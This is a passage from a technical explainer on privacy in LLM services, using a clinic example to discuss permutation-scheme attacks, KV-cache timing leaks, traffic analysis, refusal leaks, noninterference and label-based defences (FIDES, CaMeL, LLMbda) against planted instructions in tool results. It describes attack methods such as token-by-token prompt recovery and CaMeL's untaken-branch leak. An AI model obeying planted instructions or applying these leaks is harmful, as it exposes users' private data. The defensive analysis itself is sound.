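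A simulator always receives the party's proper output, so the definition allows a party to learn whatever it can work out from that output. Charlie's model had a single weight, 5. A user who sends it 3 and gets back 15 can divide 15 by 3 to find the weight, however well the protocol hides everything else. No protocol can prevent this and still return correct answers. Learning about a real model takes many more questions, but a client can train its own model to imitate the answers it collects.

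Repeated answers can also reveal the clinic's data. Suppose Ben asks for free times every hour. Each reply is permitted, but the replies together show when each booking appeared and disappeared. If ten o'clock becomes free just after Ana tells him that she has cancelled, he can guess which appointment was hers. Better encryption would not prevent this. The clinic would have to change the ideal service, for example by updating the list of free times only once a day.

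*Synopsis* (Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues, 2025) builds such limits into a service for journalists who study political messages on WhatsApp. People donate their messages, and the service stores each one as an embedding, a list of 500 numbers that represents its meaning. A journalist types a query in ordinary language and receives a count of the donated messages with a similar meaning, usually for each day. Embeddings alone would not protect the donors, because someone could often reconstruct the original text from them. The servers therefore process the embeddings with a protocol that outputs only the query result and keeps the embeddings hidden even if a participant is malicious.

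An exact count could still expose someone. A journalist could word a query to match one person's message closely, and a count of one would suggest that the person had sent it. The service therefore adds enough random noise to the count that adding or removing any single message barely changes the chance of any answer. This is differential privacy, which a later section discusses further. A journalist could gradually remove the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers, so each count the service gives uses up part of a limited budget. Journalists can also ask whether a count exceeds some threshold, which uses the budget only when the answer is yes.

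For open-ended exploration, Synopsis lets journalists run unlimited queries on embeddings that already contain noise, but the counts tend to be too high. On 34,024 Hindi messages, queries took about 30 seconds, and the precise queries were more than 94% accurate on the researchers' benchmark tasks. The service needs encryption so that whoever runs the servers cannot read the messages, and noise on the counts so that journalists do not receive exact ones.

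### Schemes that only shuffle the numbers

Cryptography takes so much computation that some designers have turned to a faster method. Inside a language model, each token of the prompt becomes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer of the model updates. If a developer shuffles the numbers in these lists and the model's weights to match, the model still gives the same answer, almost as fast as before.

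Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STIP*, use this to protect users and a model's developer from the cloud company that runs the model:

1. The developer shuffles the weights, sends them to the cloud company and gives users the shuffles for the input and output.
2. The user's device turns the prompt into its initial list of numbers for each token, shuffles them and sends them to the cloud company.
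3. The cloud company runs the shuffled model and returns a shuffled answer.
4. The user's device puts the answer back in order.

The guarantee assumes that the cloud company follows the procedure and does not collude with the developer. In a three-month trial with a model of 70 billion weights, the system added 12% to the response time, and nobody reported a privacy incident. The lack of reports is weak evidence of privacy, since quiet copying is hard to notice.

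The paper has no simulator. Instead, Yuan and colleagues argue that the 4,096 numbers in one hidden state of a typical model can be arranged in 4,096! orders, so the cloud company has practically no chance of guessing the right one. They also rely on a bound on distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. According to the bound, shuffled data reveals on average no more about the original than a single random weighted sum of its numbers would. They concede that this is "weaker than absolute cryptographic secrecy" but conclude that recovering the input is infeasible.

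Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, recovered prompts from the hidden states of models with public weights. Their method was nearly perfectly accurate and also worked against shuffling. A companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), explains why the number of possible orders does not matter. Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values, so sorting 0.7, −1.3, 0.2 and sorting 0.2, 0.7, −1.3 both give −1.3, 0.2, 0.7. An attacker who can run the model can therefore guess a word, compute the hidden state it would produce and compare the sorted lists, without finding the shuffle. In these models a hidden state depends only on the current word and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt a word at a time. In the tests, the attack recovered nearly all of 1,000 prompts word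 for word.

The bound on distance correlation does not help either, because a single number can be enough to identify something. Ana's insurance number has no visible relation to her name, but anyone with the insurer's list can look her up. Similarly, one weighted sum may be enough to pick out a word from a known vocabulary. The bound also treats each token separately, whereas the attack exploits how each hidden state depends on earlier words. The STIP paper also gives the wrong formula for distance correlation, printing one minus the ordinary correlation instead. Identical data scores 0 on that measure, so a low score would be a bad sign.

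### Whether the attack works on STIP

Thomas and colleagues examined an earlier version of STIP, which *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) presented as the first secure protocol for its three-party setting. They tested their attack on shuffled hidden states and argued from STIP's design that it would also work against STIP. The main obstacle is that the cloud company does not have the table that turns words into their initial numbers. But many models reuse this table in their last layer, which the company holds in shuffled form. Otherwise, the company could build a vocabulary from the lists that users send.

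The attack is easier when the developer starts from a public model. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) concludes that STIP's security "collapses for open-source models". The two services that led Yuan and colleagues to design STIP, a campus chatbot and an assistant for car drivers, both run on public models with some further training.

The 2026 version makes a more modest claim, calling STIP "privacy-preserving" where the 2023 paper called it "secure". It also adds a protection. A secure area of the processor multiplies each token's numbers by a random factor, new for every query, mainly to stop anyone from copying the model. But the paper's own appendix proves that this factor disappears at the first normalisation, a step that rescales each list to a standard average and spread:

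LayerNorm(α*x*) = LayerNorm(*x*)

The cloud company carries out that step outside the secure area, and then holds the shuffled but no longer scaled hidden states that the attack needs. The attack should therefore also work on the 2026 version, at least when the cloud company can obtain or rebuild the table of words, though Thomas and colleagues did not test that version. Yuan and colleagues do not cite or answer the attack, but they acknowledge that a cloud company posing as a user could obtain the shuffle and read the data of other users who share it. To address this, they give different groups of users different shuffles, and they used ten in the trial.

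Trying to write a simulator for the cloud company would have exposed the problem early, because the simulator would have to produce convincing shuffled hidden states without knowing the prompt. The attack would tell the real hidden states from invented ones, since it recovers the user's prompt only from the real ones. The designers could have rescued the proof only by adding "the shuffled hidden states" to the leakage function, and a reader would then have asked what those reveal. Shuffling does work in Almeida and colleagues' sorting program, where the servers see only the results of comparisons, whereas in STIP the cloud company sees the numbers themselves.

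It also matters which party sees the shuffled values. Thomas and colleagues count *PermLLM* (2024) among the schemes they broke. *PermLLM* acknowledges that it has no proof of secrecy and points to the more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders. But in its scheme the user receives the shuffled values, not the provider, and a user gains nothing by recovering their own prompt. GELO therefore still treats PermLLM as secure. Writing out what each party sees would settle most of this disagreement.

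Giving the shuffled values to the user may put the provider's model at risk instead. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) reports an attack that recovers a model's weights despite shuffling, apart from differences that do not affect its behaviour. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy predicted text almost as well as the original.

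Without a proof, a designer can only show that known attacks fail. *CENTAUR* (2024) did so for a scheme that hides some of the values STIP exposes, but Thomas and colleagues then argued that their attack applies to it. They first found that shuffling combined with a little random noise stopped their attack, but warned that a better attack might succeed. *Hidden No More* reports success against various defences that use noise. It also proposes a replacement called Cascade, which divides the tokens of the prompt among several parties. The argument for Cascade is that it withstands their attack and earlier ones, which is the same kind of claim CENTAUR's designers made.

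## What can be seen besides the text

The clinic's first specification listed only the text of the replies and any file or message Ben receives. The ideal service likewise let Ben learn only the reply. But Ben can also time a reply and notice when the assistant refuses, and either could tell him something about Ana that the text does not. Security researchers call an unintended route like this a side channel.

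### Shared caches

Before a language model writes anything, it has to process the whole prompt. Providers often keep the intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for five minutes to a day. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses the stored results and the reply starts sooner. If several customers share one cache, one of them can infer from a quick reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

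Suppose the clinic's program sends the model its standing instructions, then the patient's message, then the records it has fetched. Ana writes, "I take a blood thinner and need a tooth out on Tuesday." If Ben sends the same sentence an hour later, his prompt matches hers up to the end of that sentence, so his reply may start a little sooner than if nobody had sent it before. If it does, he learns that some patient wrote the sentence, but not which one.

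An attacker can guess a prompt one piece at a time, which is easier than guessing a whole sentence. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt other users' prompts token by token. The server they studied gave priority to requests that matched more stored text, so they could tell which guesses matched from the order of the replies, without timing them. On a model with 13 billion weights, they recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time on average when they knew the template around it, and 95% of the time with no background knowledge. In one case they learned a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. Ben would not need to know the clinic's template, because the clinic's program adds it for him.

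Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers compared the reply times with those for entirely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches across all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for its embedding model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within one customer's organisation. The timings also indicated the embedding model's type of architecture, which OpenAI had not published. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

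Commercial providers now limit each cache to an organisation, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). This does not separate Ben from Ana, because both reach the model through the clinic's account. Resellers create the same problem. *CacheProbe* (2026) tested three providers through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. All three kept caches apart for customers who connected directly or supplied their own credentials, but by default OpenRouter used its own credentials for everyone, so its customers shared caches. *KeyPooling* (2026) concludes that isolation depends on the path a request takes, so the clinic cannot determine from the provider's policy alone whether its users' caches are kept apart.

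### Why hiding a cache hit fails

Some designers have proposed keeping the shared cache and delaying the fast replies until they look slow. Sun and Xiao show that an attacker can get around this by timing a few of their own requests that were waiting behind the delayed one. A server processes requests in steps of limited size and starts the next step as soon as work is waiting. When one request reuses stored results, the skipped work moves every request behind it forward by the same amount. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind finish 68 or 69 milliseconds sooner.

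An attack's score is the chance that it answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the chance that it gives that answer when the text is not. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With recorded production traffic running on one server at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays did little to lower the score. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes, among other measures, delays that vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but the attack still scored above 0.98 against them under load. Lowering the score to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply.

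Positive answers can be wrong even when the score is high. If one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, the test results guarantee only that at least 14% of positive answers are right. Sun and Xiao ran their own servers and did not test any commercial service.

Their proof applies more widely. Let ε be the highest score any attacker can reach, *k* the number of other customers who have sent a text, and *R* the range over which a customer's benefit can vary. For a customer within ordinary rate limits, the average benefit from sharing that text is then at most

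*Rk*ε

If replies take up to ten seconds, two other customers have sent the same text and ε is 0.01, sharing computation saves the customer at most 0.2 seconds on average. The saving is limited because a customer who gets a faster reply can also measure the difference. A provider that leaks nothing can still reduce its own computing work, but it cannot use that saving to reply faster.

The clinic should therefore ask for separate caches between patients. The provider can mix a different value, called a salt, into each patient's cache labels, so that one patient's prompt never matches another's. *Mirage* (2026) calls separate caches the most direct defence and notes that they give up the benefit of shared text. *Governing the KV Cache* keeps much of that benefit by starting the salt where a shared template ends. The clinic's standing instructions could then stay in a common cache, and the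 text after them would go in a separate cache for each patient. Ben might still learn that somebody had used the assistant recently, and the clinic can add that to his leakage function. This depends on the provider accepting a salt from the clinic. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, already accepts one with each request.

### The size and timing of encrypted messages

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length or when it is sent. Chat services usually send a reply a few letters or words at a time, and each encrypted piece is longer than its text by a constant amount. Whoever runs the user's wireless network, the user's internet provider, and any government with access to the provider's lines can therefore see the size of each piece and the time between pieces.

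McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether classifiers trained only on packet sizes and times could identify a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. On a scale where 100% means ranking every conversation on the topic above every unrelated one, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

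Their projection to mass surveillance is less well supported. It assumes one conversation on the target topic for every 10,000 others, and for 17 models it projects a classifier that catches 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. But even if all 11,716 background questions had served as test cases and none had raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000. At that rate, the classifier would raise two or three false alarms for each real conversation on the topic, and it would miss most of the real ones. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's own account of the work, also describes these figures as projections limited by the data.

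OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this only lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time or adding dummy messages lowered it by similar amounts on that model, though larger groups of tokens worked much better on most other models. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service, but McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that better attacks could change this.

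Traffic can reveal more than the topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From encrypted traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six kinds of request was made with 76.7% accuracy. When teams of agents worked on a task, they identified which of ten kinds it was with up to 90.7% accuracy, and they could still detect the task from a single agent's traffic. The researchers ran the models on their own machines and had the classifier choose from a fixed list of answers, so the results do not show how well commercial padding works. Still, the clinic has reason to examine the traffic between its program and the provider, since a conversation that leads to an insurance claim may produce a different pattern from one that leads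 to a booking.

In the clinic's ideal service, the network operator's leakage was "the time and length of each encrypted message". That entry is accurate, but when a reply is sent piece by piece, the times and lengths may be enough to show that Ana asked about an extraction. The clinic could send each reply whole, pad it to a multiple of 2,000 characters and list only the number of blocks as leakage. Ana would then have to wait for the complete reply instead of reading it as it arrives.

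### Refusals that confirm a record exists

Suppose Ben asks when Ana's next appointment is, and the assistant replies, "I can't share another patient's appointments." When he asks about an invented name, it replies, "We have no patient by that name." Ben now knows that Ana is a patient. A test that searches replies for protected fields would find nothing wrong with the refusal. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example "Access to your medical records is denied", which confirms to an unauthorised person that the records exist.

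Their design distinguishes three results of a lookup: the system is withholding a record, it cannot reach one, or it has none. Where existence must stay secret, a function converts all three to the same value before the part of the program that words the reply receives anything:

View(withheld) = View(unavailable) = View(unknown)

That part receives the same input in every case, so it cannot treat the cases differently. He and Yu tested their design on 24 handwritten cases. They used no language model and had no general check that replies match, so the tests do not show whether a deployed assistant would keep its replies uniform.

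An assistant that refuses only when it has something to protect reveals, by refusing, that it holds the information. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial agents reveal from memory, counts refusals on privacy grounds separately from statements that the information is unavailable. A test that scored both as "no disclosure" would miss this leak.

The clinic can answer Ben's question with "I can only discuss your own appointments" whether or not Ana is a patient. The reply is true in both cases and withholds nothing he is entitled to know. A question from Ana herself is harder to answer. Suppose she writes from a new phone and asks whether she is booked on Tuesday, but has not yet proved who she is.

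The clinic could tell everyone who asks, "If we have a booking under that name, we'll text the details to the number on file." A stranger learns nothing from this reply. But if Ana's booking never went through, or the clinic has her old number, she waits for a text that does not come and cannot tell why. If the calendar is down, she gets the same reply, so she does not know to try again later.

Alternatively, the clinic could confirm a booking to anyone who gives a patient's name and date of birth. Ana would get her answer at once, but anyone else who knows those details could also find out about her booking. The specification would then have to list this as a permitted disclosure. A dental clinic might accept that, since most people see a dentist, but an addiction clinic probably could not, because being a patient there is itself sensitive.

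A uniform reply must also take the same time for every name. If the program sends the text message before it answers, replies will be slower for real patients' names than for invented ones, and Ben can time them to learn which names are real. The program should answer first and look up the booking afterwards.

### Listing, removing or excluding a channel

The clinic can list a channel as permitted leakage, remove it or openly exclude it from the guarantee. Listing and excluding both leave the channel open, but only listing limits what it can reveal. If the clinic lists the number of 2,000-character blocks, a simulator must use that number to reproduce the lengths the network operator sees, so the operator can learn nothing from the lengths beyond that number. If the clinic excludes message length, the proof doesn't cover it, and length may reveal anything. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier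 work in which researchers reconstructed plausible replies from the lengths of their tokens.

A specification sometimes has to exclude a channel to be accurate, because an operator cannot promise much about equipment it does not control. The guarantee proposed by He and Yu excludes side channels that bypass their checks, such as debug logs and cached prompts, and they advise operators to list every route into and out of the system. Sun and Xiao want providers that share caches between customers to make sharing an explicit option and state what it leaks.

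A first attempt for the clinic might look like this:

| Channel | Observer | Choice | Entry in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached patient messages | Ben | Remove | The provider keeps a separate cache for each patient |
| Cached standing instructions | Ben | List | Whether anyone has used the assistant recently |
| Refusals about other patients | Ben | Remove | The reply is the same whether or not a record exists |
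| Length of replies | Network operator | List | The number of 2,000-character blocks |
| Timing of replies | Network operator | Exclude | No protection against what anyone infers from the time a message travels |

However, excluding timing undermines the padding. A model takes longer to write a longer reply, so a network operator who measures the wait can estimate the length the padding was supposed to hide. The clinic would have to send replies only at fixed intervals, such as every fifteen seconds, or stop claiming to hide their length.

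## Noninterference, or outputs that do not depend on a secret

Padding replies, refusing everyone in the same words and giving each patient a separate cache are all meant to ensure that Ben sees the same thing whatever Ana's record contains. This property is called noninterference. It is stricter than matching an ideal service, because an ideal service may give Ben an output that depends on Ana's record.

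### Deleting one person's actions

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine that several people share. Each user gives commands, a command may change the machine's state, and what a user sees depends on that state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from any users, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after it. A group of users *G* does not interfere with a group *G′* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

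out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* without *G*'s commands, *u*)

In the clinic, *G* is Ana and *G′* is Ben. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that she has started a blood thinner, and Ben then asks when the clinic opens. Ben must get the same answer as he would if Ana had never written. The equation must hold for every sequence, including one in which Ben asks a thousand questions before and after her message.

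Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not initially exist. If the commands that create, change and delete the file do not interfere with a user, the machine must always report to that user that the file does not exist, even after somebody creates it. An assistant that replies "I can't share another patient's appointments" only when it finds a patient with the requested name breaks this rule.

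Most earlier rules stated who could open which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that such rules describe a mechanism, and that a system can follow them and still be obviously insecure. For example, a rule that Ben may not open Ana's record does not stop an assistant from opening it and reading it to him. Noninterference concerns only what Ben observes, regardless of how the information reaches him.

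The 1982 definition protects users' commands but not data already stored in the system. If the clinic loaded Ana's record before anyone gave a command, deleting her commands does not remove the record, and the assistant could recite it to Ben without violating the definition. Later definitions therefore compare two starting states that look the same to the observer and differ only in the secret.

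### Systems that answer partly at random

Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the comparison has to be between probabilities. For every message *m* that Ben can send, everything *o* that he might see, and any two versions *r* and *r′* of Ana's record,

Pr[Ben sees *o* | *m*, *r*] = Pr[Ben sees *o* | *m*, *r′*]

For a longer conversation, *m* is Ben's whole method of choosing questions and *o* is everything he receives.

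Suppose the assistant answers "We open at eight" 70% of the time and "Our doors open at 8 am" 30% of the time. If Ana's record lists a blood thinner, the proportions shift to 60% and 40%. Both replies are harmless and neither mentions Ana, but the assistant violates noninterference. If Ben asked a thousand times, he would expect about 400 replies of the second kind if her record lists the drug and 300 if it doesn't, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

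### Why most guarantees ignore halting

A program can also reveal a secret by failing to finish. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, discuss a program that runs forever if the secret is zero and otherwise stops. Strict noninterference forbids such a program. To enforce it, a checking tool would have to prove that every loop ends, which is difficult, or ban every loop whose length depends on a secret, which would rule out a program that goes through Ana's list of medicines one by one.

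Most tools avoid the problem by guaranteeing only that runs which finish will agree. Askarov and colleagues show that, under this guarantee, a program that produces output as it runs can reveal more than the one bit per run usually assumed, which is whether the run finished. Their example counts up from zero, outputs each number publicly and gets stuck when it reaches the secret, so the last number output is the secret. Well-known checking tools accept this program.

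They also prove that an attacker can do no better than this kind of counting, which takes impractically long if the secret is a random cryptographic key. But many secrets in a clinic are short. A date of birth has about 36,500 possible values over a century, and a computer can count through them almost instantly.

Whether to accept this weakness depends on who wrote the program. Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, consider the weaker guarantee reasonable for code whose author is not trying to exploit it, but not for untrusted code. When an AI system writes and runs its own programs, the clinic should treat a program as untrusted if the model read a stranger's web page before writing it.

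### Labels and the readers rule

A monitor on a live service observes one run at a time. Pandey and colleagues proved that such a monitor must either miss violations or sometimes block a harmless run. Label tracking does the latter.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. A label is stricter if it has fewer readers or marks the data as untrusted. Data may move only to a place with an equal or stricter label.

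When the system combines two pieces of data, only readers allowed to see both may see the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece is. If Ana, the clinic and the insurer may read one document, and Ana and the clinic may read another, only Ana and the clinic may read a summary of both. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced it. The result of a tool call gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.

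Before each tool call, ordinary software outside the model applies two rules:

1. Readers rule: the call may send data only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* is the set of recipients, every member of *R* must be in *S*.
2. Trust rule: the call may have real consequences, such as changing a booking, only if no untrusted data influenced it.

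The readers rule does not stop a planted instruction from influencing the model, but it limits where the data can go afterwards.

Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels in this way guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, if any run's sequence of tool calls is held fixed, changing the secrets must not change anything those calls write to public places. But the choice of calls may depend on the secrets.

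Suppose the assistant calls a courier to collect a blood sample whenever that day's patient takes a blood thinner. The request contains nothing from the record, so explicit secrecy allows it, but the courier can work out that the patient takes a blood thinner. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects once the assistant had read something secret. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and it does not cover timing or message length.

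### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana writes, "Please claim for Tuesday's extraction, find out what I can eat afterwards and book me a check-up." Under the clinic's rules, Ana, the clinic and the insurer may read this message and the details of her treatment. The model reads everything directly, and the provider counts as trusted, so the rules do not treat it as a recipient.

| What happens | Conversation's label afterwards | Decision |
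|---|---|---|
| The program loads the clinic's instructions | Anyone may read; trusted | None needed |
| Ana's message arrives | Ana, clinic, insurer; trusted | None needed |
| The model asks for the treatment and its cost, and the program supplies them | Ana, clinic, insurer; trusted | Allowed |
| The model sends the claim to the insurer | Ana, clinic, insurer; trusted | Allowed, because the insurer is a permitted reader |
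| The insurer's confirmation arrives | Ana, clinic, insurer; untrusted | None needed |
| The model tries to search for "soft food after an extraction" | Unchanged | Blocked, because the search company is not a permitted reader |
| The model tries to book the check-up | Unchanged | Blocked, because the conversation now contains untrusted text |

The rules would protect Ana if the insurer's confirmation contained a planted instruction to email her file to a stranger, since the stranger is not a permitted reader. But they also block two things she asked for. They block the search, even though its words do not identify her, because labels depend on the source of data and not its content. They block the check-up booking because the model requested it after reading the insurer's text, and the program cannot determine whether that text affected the request.

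FIDES normally labels the user's own messages public. That would suit an office assistant asked to summarise a report, but it would be wrong here because Ana's message mentions her treatment.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but cannot call tools. Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026) that CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy for each tool.

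CaMeL has no proof comparable to the one for FIDES. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways to get a secret past its tracking. One exploits code that does not run. When a secret decides whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the change takes place. The following program, adapted from their example about a bank balance, uses this to reveal to a stranger whether Ana takes a blood thinner.

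| Step | If Ana takes one | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set *x* and *y* to "yes" | Both are public | Both are public |
| 2. If Ana takes a blood thinner, set *x* to "no" | *x* becomes "no" and secret | Nothing happens; *x* stays "yes" and public |
| 3. If *x* is "yes", set *y* to "no" | Nothing happens; *y* stays "yes" and public | *y* becomes "no" and stays public |
| 4. If *y* is "yes", email the stranger | The email goes out | No email goes out |

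In both cases *y* matches the secret but is labeled "public", so the check in step 4 detects no leak. Computer scientists have known about this trick since the 1970s.

The other leak comes from repetition. When CaMeL's policy blocks a program, an ordinary loop outside the tracking lets the planning model try again. Whether an attempt succeeds can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. An attacker who can steer the attempts could test whether the first digit of Ana's insurance number is above four, then keep narrowing it down. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one value out of a million. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but without a proof that this is enough.

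In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) describe a design in which a model has to write programs that pass a language's built-in checks. They conclude that the guarantee covers the whole system only if the developer's own code, including the code that handles retries, is subject to the same checks.

### A theorem about every program

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents, so that they could prove noninterference for every program written in it. Every value and every conversation with the model has a label. A program can copy a conversation, clear it or run code the model has written. That code runs under the label of the conversation it came from, so its results cannot have a less restrictive label.

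LLMbda prevents the untaken-branch leak by stopping a run when a secret causes it to try to add to a public conversation. Stopping can itself reveal a bit of information, so the theorem has to allow for runs that do not finish. Garby and colleagues first compared only the runs that finish, but that definition was wrong. The example below illustrates the definition they adopted, using invented percentages for Ben's question about opening hours.

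| What Ben sees | Ana takes a blood thinner | Ana does not | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We open at eight" | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| "Our doors open at 8 am" | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Nothing, because the run did not finish | 2% | 4% | Not counted |

The larger figures for the two replies add up to 100%, so both columns could come from one distribution of replies, with different runs failing to finish. If they added up to more than 100%, no such distribution could exist, and the system would violate the definition. Under the definition, the differences between the columns for the two replies can add up to at most the sum of the two chances of not finishing. Here both totals are 6%. If every run finishes, the columns must be identical.

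The theorem states that every LLMbda program satisfies this definition for every observer. To prove it, Garby and colleagues describe a second version of the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs. This version skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too strict for the observer and returns an empty value instead, so it behaves identically whatever Ana's record contains. Skipping a computation can let a run finish that would otherwise have stopped, but it never stops a run that would have finished. Each visible result is therefore at least as likely in the second version as in the real system, so both columns could come from the second version's distribution.

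The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The interpreter that calls the model is also a Lean program, and another theorem proves that its results follow the distribution described in the security theorem. The proof therefore covers the software that runs as well as a description of it.

The theorem needs no assumption that the model behaves well. It holds even if the model obeys every planted instruction, but it does depend on the following:

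- Each of the model's replies depends only on the conversation and chance, with no hidden memory linking one call to another.
- The program contains all its tools and data. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, because a real assistant calls outside services.
- For the labels to protect Ana, the clinic must label each source correctly and put a check on every tool that can send data out.

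The theorem covers the conversation and the final result, so it gives no protection against someone who times the replies. It also leaves the retry problem partly open. LLMbda tracks labels through loops inside its own programs, but a clinic that put an ordinary retry script around the interpreter would bring the leak back. Ben could also retry by hand if he found a question for which Ana's record determined whether the run stopped or finished.

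### What the AgentDojo tests add

AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks for AI agents in office work, chat, travel and banking. The tests plant instructions in the material an agent reads and record whether the agent completes the task and whether the attack succeeds. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran every combination three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs.

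Randori writes a plan as code and tests it on an invented account, where it can correct mistakes without touching real data. It then runs the finished plan on the user's account. Its code may also relabel untrusted data as trusted, for instance to pay a bill described in a file. A second theorem proves that this relabelling cannot leak a secret, but it can let an attacker influence a payment.

Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could have told the attacker's payment from the intended one only by judging what the file said, which labels do not record.

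The low number is weaker evidence for labels than it seems. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never include, so planning before reading anything was enough to defeat it. With its policies switched off, CaMeL let through only five attacks in 622 completed runs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) does not test on AgentDojo, partly because leading models now resist that benchmark's planted instructions without any defence.

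The clearer difference is in usefulness. This table shows how many of the banking tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without relabelling | Not tested | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and far more than CaMeL did with them. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and part of its lead comes from relabelling. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the results do not show whether Randori without relabelling is better than CaMeL with policies.

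### When labels spread until nothing may leave

Ana's request illustrates the main practical objection to labels. A model mixes everything it reads, so its output must carry the strictest combination of the labels on its input. If the assistant opens a note that only the clinic may read, then only the clinic may read anything it writes afterwards. It can no longer send the insurer a claim, and if the rule is applied strictly, it cannot even answer Ana.

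Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a conversation's label can only stay the same or get stricter. With four possible readers and two levels of trust, it can tighten at most five times, after which nobody is allowed to read the conversation. They also prove that an agent cannot remove a block on sending data by reading more information.

FIDES is designed to prevent the problem by hiding strictly labeled data from the main model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES stores it under a name such as "confirmation 1" and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents, and the conversation's label does not change. If FIDES had stored the insurer's confirmation this way, the assistant could have booked Ana's check-up.

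With the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a simple agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. Both models have since been superseded. Hiding text works less well when the next step depends on it. If Ana wants a check-up only when the insurer will pay for it, the system has to read the insurer's answer. A separate model can do this, but its output inherits the strict label unless the clinic decides to release it.

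#### Checking the whole plan first

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, calls the planning model once for each request. The model writes a complete plan in a restricted language with six kinds of step, and ordinary software checks the labels throughout the plan before anything runs. The software checks both branches of every condition, including the one that will not run, so the untaken-branch leak cannot occur. When SPA rejects a plan, it does not tell the model why or ask for another, which prevents the retry leak.

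Because the check uses labels and not values, a rejection shows only that the plan involved restricted data, not what the data was. SPA also uses labels for the final reply, where a marker replaces any item the user is not allowed to read, whatever its value.

With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, turning on label checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs without the checks and in none of the 949 attacked runs with them. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests and carries stored results between them, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

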